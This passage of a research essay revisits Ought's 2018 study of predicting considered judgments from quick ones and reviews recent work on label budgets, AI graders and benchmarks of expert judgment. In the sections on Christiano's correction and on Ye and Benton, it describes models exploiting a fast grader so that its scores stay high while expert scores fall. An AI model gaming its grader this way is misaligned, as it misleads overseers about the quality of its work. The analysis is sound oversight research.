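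ThinkAgain's users had the easier task of choosing between true and false. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier result of nearly 70% accuracy for GPT-3 on that version of the task. The paid workers in the 2017 pilot had reached 65% with up to nine minutes and a search engine, though on a different sample of claims. Newer models still make errors on this task. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro F1 of about 0.70 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 mini at separating true from false PolitiFact claims, and a slightly higher score for the full GPT-5.4.

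Memorization makes all these results harder to interpret. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 25,000 professionally checked claims that grows every quarter, and tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores dropped for claims published after the models' training data ended. Every statement in the 2018 dataset predates those cutoffs, so a current model may reproduce a verdict from its training data instead of assessing the statement.

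### Language models on Fermi questions

For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 small and mid-sized open models. A single answer was within about a factor of three of the truth on 12 to 34% of questions, depending on the model, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63%. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

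Averaging 30 answers from the same model cut the error by a median of only 1.7%, because a model that misjudges a question tends to misjudge it in the same direction each time. Different models also shared many of their errors. Collaborative filtering has a similar limit. If most users hold the same false belief about a quantity, collecting more of their answers will not reveal the truth, though it would help predict the next user's answer, which was the goal in 2018.

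Small commercial models have been overconfident on such questions. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku for ranges that should contain the answer 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it about 65% of the time. They largely fixed this by measuring how far the answers fell outside the ranges on a separate set of questions, then widening all the ranges to match.

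These results probably understate what a current model could do on ThinkAgain's questions. The models tested were far from the strongest available, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning. Their models also had to produce a number, while ThinkAgain's users only had to say whether a quantity was below a threshold. A model that puts Moscow's population at five million, for example, would still get the clock question right. With a search engine and a calculator, a strong model should answer nearly all of ThinkAgain's questions correctly.

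### Can the 2018 hope be tested now?

A model could now supply the truth for most of the dataset, but Evans and colleagues already had it, and Clairvoyant Mean shows roughly how much knowing the truth improves predictions on its own. A language model could add more by judging from the wording which questions people find hard, which false claims sound plausible, and who is likely to change their mind after a few minutes of research. The 2018 table does not measure this ability.

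*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that language models can predict slow judgments. It compares a real panel, which deliberated on whether to resume building a plant, with simulated panelists based on survey records and run on six language models, including GPT-6-sol. In the real panel, support for resuming rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after members received information. Among the simulated panelists, reading summaries lowered support in five of the six models, by up to 28 points. After simulated deliberation, a majority of the panelists in every model favored halting construction. Yet when asked directly what the real panel had recommended, every model answered correctly that it had recommended resuming.

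Knowing the outcome of a deliberation was evidently not enough to reproduce how people reached it. But the comparison concerns a group's policy preferences, and a person's probability for a factual claim may be easier to predict, especially given their first guess.

Ought has left the questions, human answers and original models online, so anyone could rerun the test with a current language model and add the missing condition without fast judgments. No later study appears to have used the dataset. Anyone who reruns the test will have to check whether the model's training data includes the volunteers' answers, which have been public for years.

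## Using a few slow judgments and many fast ones to supervise AI

Christiano's 2016 proposal starts from labels that become more reliable as more resources go into producing them. One of his examples is a person's answers to the same question after longer and longer reflection.

Christiano connects the labels through a chain of predictors. Suppose one model learns to predict a person's one-minute answer. Its predictions then help train a model of the ten-minute answer, which helps train a model of the answer after a full day. Each later model should need fewer labels than it would on its own, because it starts from a reasonable guess.

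### Correcting the cheap predictions

A chain like this can pass errors along. If people's one-minute answers are systematically too generous, the model's predictions of their ten-minute answers may be too generous too. Christiano's correction removes such errors on average.

Call the cheap model's prediction f and the expensive label y, and suppose developers obtain the expensive label with probability ε. Where they have no expensive label, they train on f. Where they have one, they train on

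f + (y − f)/ε

If f = 0.6, y = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the training target is 0.6 nine times out of ten. One time in ten, the correction adds (0.9 − 0.6)/0.1 = 3, and the target is 3.6. The average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.9, which is the slow label y. A target of 3.6 is not a valid probability, but a model that minimizes squared error over many similar cases learns the average.

The average is right however bad f is, as long as developers choose the cases for expensive labels at random. If reviewers skip difficult cases, f's errors on them stay in the training data.

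The price of the correction is noise. The variance it adds to the target is

((1 − ε)/ε) × (y − f)²

In the example, this variance is 9 × 0.09 = 0.81, so the standard deviation is 0.9 for a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. If f were 0.85, the standard deviation would be 0.15. Cheap labels therefore help only if they bring f close enough to y. If f is no closer to y than a fixed guess of 50%, the developer could have used that guess and saved the money spent on the labels.

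Evans and colleagues did not test this method in 2018, but their scores allow a rough estimate of its benefit. Under heavy masking, which left slow judgments for about 3% of cases, the best algorithms had a squared error of 0.127 on Politifact, against 0.137 for always guessing 50%. Using such an algorithm as f would have reduced the added noise by about 7%. A developer could have achieved the same reduction by guessing 50% everywhere and collecting slow judgments for 3.2% of cases instead of 3%. On Fermi, the equivalent share is about 3.7%. These are small gains for thousands of fast judgments, although a better predictor would increase them.

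The correction also addresses the worry that a system will exploit the gap between fast signals and considered judgment, but it may do so slowly. Suppose a system finds an output that f scores at 1 and a careful reviewer would score at 0, and reviewers check one output in a thousand. The target is 1 when the output isn't checked and −999 when it is. The average is correct, but the system will produce the bad output about a thousand times before the first correction arrives. That delay may be tolerable for lecture recommendations, but not for an action that does serious harm the first time.

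Christiano suggested a similar arrangement for online forums, which he called virtual moderation. Software would use readers' reactions to predict how a trusted moderator would rule on a comment, and the moderator would rule on only a small sample. Because readers' votes would count only as evidence of the moderator's verdict, a group that votes down everything it dislikes would lose influence once the software had learned that the moderator rarely agrees with it.

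### How to divide a fixed budget

Christiano's formula takes ε as given, but a developer has to decide how much of the budget to spend on expensive labels. The 2017 pilot was a first attempt to answer this question. The draft paper in Evans's slides counts each correct answer as seven minutes of human work, although the team got the answers from a script or from PolitiFact without doing that work. At that rate, an hour of work yields eight or nine correct answers or 720 five-second guesses on Fermi questions. But Evans compared only two mixtures of quick and slower judgments, which is too few to identify the best one.

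Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, varied the mixture of correct and cheap labels much more systematically. They used standard yes-or-no language tasks with known answers, such as whether a sentence is a sensible continuation of a text. A correct label cost one imaginary dollar. A cheap label cost ten cents and came from a small language model that was often wrong. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

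The table shows the best accuracy this basic method reached at each budget, averaged over three tasks, and the mixture that achieved it.

| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Developers with very little money should expect the best results from buying only cheap labels, because the few dozen correct labels they could buy instead are too few to train on. Developers with a lot of money can buy enough correct labels to teach the model nearly everything it will learn, so cheap labels add nothing. A mixture works best for budgets in between, because cheap labels improve the model quickly at first, but eventually more of them barely help and correct labels become the better purchase.

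The shares in the table are percentages of the number of labels, not of the money spent. With a budget of $257, buying nine cheap labels for every correct one splits the money roughly evenly between the two kinds. With $1,025, the cheap labels take only about 4% of the budget, so the mixed range is narrower than the table suggests.

Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels for the examples where the model was least certain after training on the cheap labels. Evans and colleagues similarly hoped to skip research on claims where a quick answer is already reliable. Choosing examples this way raised accuracy from 77% to 79% on a $257 budget, which is within the margin of error, and made no difference on the larger budgets. Adding two worked examples to each question helped more on a $65 budget, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%.

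These results support the idea that a mixture can beat either kind of label alone, but they apply only loosely to human judgment. The cheap labels came from a small model, whose mistakes may differ from those of a person in a hurry. The imaginary budget also leaves out the 8,000 correct answers used to train that model. Finally, the expensive labels cost only ten times as much as the cheap ones, whereas in Evans and colleagues' lecture example, one careful evaluation costs as much as 600 quick ones.

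Another reason for caution is that larger models needed far fewer correct labels. On a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy after only ten training examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so cheap labels weren't useful. Mallen and Belrose see this as weak evidence that the mixed range moves to smaller budgets as models grow. A plausible explanation is that the large model could already answer the questions and needed the labels mainly to learn what the task was. But a model can't work out from general knowledge alone what Alice in particular will conclude after a day of research, so predicting her judgment may still take many labels.

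### Replacing the quick human with an AI grader

A language model can now grade another model's work in seconds, which gives developers another source of fast judgments. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much such a grader can reduce the need for expert supervision. They trained two models on tasks without clear right answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. A copy of each model did the routine grading during its training, and a much stronger model stood in for the expert.

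When Ye and Benton trained a model against the fast grader alone, the expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps while the fast grader's scores stayed high. Evans had predicted this divergence in 2017, although here both judges were AI models. To correct it, Ye and Benton returned to the expert during training, collected written feedback on the model's latest work, updated the fast grader and continued training.

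They measured success against training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert evaluations. When they retrained the grader on the expert's full written assessments, Haiku achieved the same improvement with 10 times fewer evaluations. Qwen achieved about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer, and all of it with three times fewer.

Putting the expert's advice into the grader's instructions, without retraining the grader, worked less well. Both models then achieved at most about 35% of the improvement, which for Haiku was no better than using the original grader and stopping at the right moment. Ye and Benton also tried sending the expert the examples where the grader was most uncertain or disagreed most with the expert, but neither method produced a better grader than choosing examples at random.

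A grader trained on the expert's scores without the written reasoning was much easier to exploit. This fits a suggestion at the end of Evans's slides that predicting slow judgments without a quick guess to start from would require data on how people deliberate, such as their scratchpads and search histories. It is hard to tell what changed Alice's mind from her final probability of 20%. Her notes might show a good deal more, and collecting them would take almost no extra work once she had done the research.

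The reduction is large, but a tenth of 100,000 evaluations is still about 10,000, which would take a human expert five years of full-time work at an hour each. Ye and Benton's expert was a model, so their experiment doesn't show how long people should deliberate. It also includes no quick human judgments to compare with slow ones.

### How well models predict expert judgments

A developer could avoid most of these costs if a language model could already predict what experts would conclude. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

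The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had reported strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The models had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60% accuracy, and the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would be right 77% of the time, based on the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

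The models are hard to rank because a model that guesses at random on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. Some proposals also appear in as many as ten pairs, so the benchmark provides less independent evidence than 92 unrelated pairs would.

Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the experts arose because models often judged a proposal by how well it answered the question that had prompted it. The researchers had told both the experts and the models not to dwell on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question, lowered its average considerably. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

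Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both of the formats that Baig and colleagues tried.

The human judgments were fairly quick. Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. ThinkAgain's volunteers had up to eight minutes for a political claim. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that this was enough time for a considered opinion, and thought that the models also had too few resources because they could not search the web. Another objected to comparing people who had talked to a colleague with models that had not. The person who replied conceded that "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" would describe the human side more fairly.

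The extra deliberation did not make the researchers agree more overall. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of researchers outside the discussion 53% of the time, compared with 49% afterward. Agreement rose only among judgments held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% figure is based on just 65 comparisons.

Transcripts of the discussions help explain why. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, problems that more time or a conversation can fix. But people can think for days and still disagree about how well a technique will work, which accounted for another 23%, or about how much weight to give qualities such as importance and novelty, which accounted for 21%.

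It therefore matters whose judgment a model is supposed to predict. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of earlier ratings, some models looked for techniques that particular researchers tended to like. Baig and colleagues consider this a flawed shortcut because they wanted to measure research judgment in general. But it would be sensible for Evans's purpose, since Alice's known preferences are some of the best evidence about her final opinion.

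TASTE's underlying data are closer than those of the other recent studies to the pairs of judgments that Evans and colleagues wanted, because the same researchers scored the same proposals before and after discussion. But the earlier scores took about six minutes each, which is not fast by the 2018 definition. The models also had to predict the researcher's final preference without seeing that researcher's earlier scores for those proposals.

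Ought does not appear to have returned to predicting slow judgments from fast ones. It moved on to factored evaluation, in which people judge an answer by dividing the evaluation into small pieces, and then to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models.
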